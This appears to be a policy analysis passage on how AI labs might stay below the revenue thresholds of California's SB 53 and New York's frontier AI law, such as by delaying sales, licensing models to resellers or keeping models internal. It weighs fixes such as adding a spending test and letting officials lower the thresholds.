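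The largest labs can't realistically stay under SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold by selling less. At its October run rate, Anthropic earns that much in a little over two days. But a smaller lab could delay contracts until January, or report its sales without its partners' share. The law uses the term "gross revenues" but doesn't define how to count sales through a cloud platform. A lab with patient investors could also sell nothing for years while it trained its models.

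A developer could try to stay below a revenue threshold by splitting its sales between companies. SB 53 therefore adds the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. This stops a lab from avoiding the threshold by moving its sales into a subsidiary, but it might not stop a lab from licensing its model cheaply to an independent company that sells it to everyone else. New York's amended act may cover such a deal, because the New York State Senate's text defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, though a court would have to decide whether a licence agreement counts.

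**Keeping models internal.** A lab already above the $500 million threshold avoids only some reporting by keeping a model internal. Both states still require it to send a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the summaries are confidential, and the lab has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. The state might therefore learn of a dangerous internal model while the public and most safety researchers did not. A lab below the threshold doesn't have to send the summaries.

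**Reducing profit.** O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could escape the Windfall Clause through contractual loopholes or strategic accounting. They think careful drafting could solve part of the problem, but would not stop a company from deliberately refusing to pay.

Lawmakers could make evasion harder by covering any developer that passes either a revenue test or a spending test, because a lab can postpone sales much more easily than it can train a frontier model without paying for chips. California could consider this change when its Department of Technology recommends whether to update SB 53's definitions, which it must do by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, and whether the company can tell this before it starts training.

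However, the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official change the thresholds directly, with a review at least every two years and at least 180 days' notice. Revenue that triples every year would rise ninefold between reviews two years apart. PolicyRisk describes only a power to raise the thresholds, which would exempt more companies. The official would need the power to lower the thresholds if smaller developers became dangerous.
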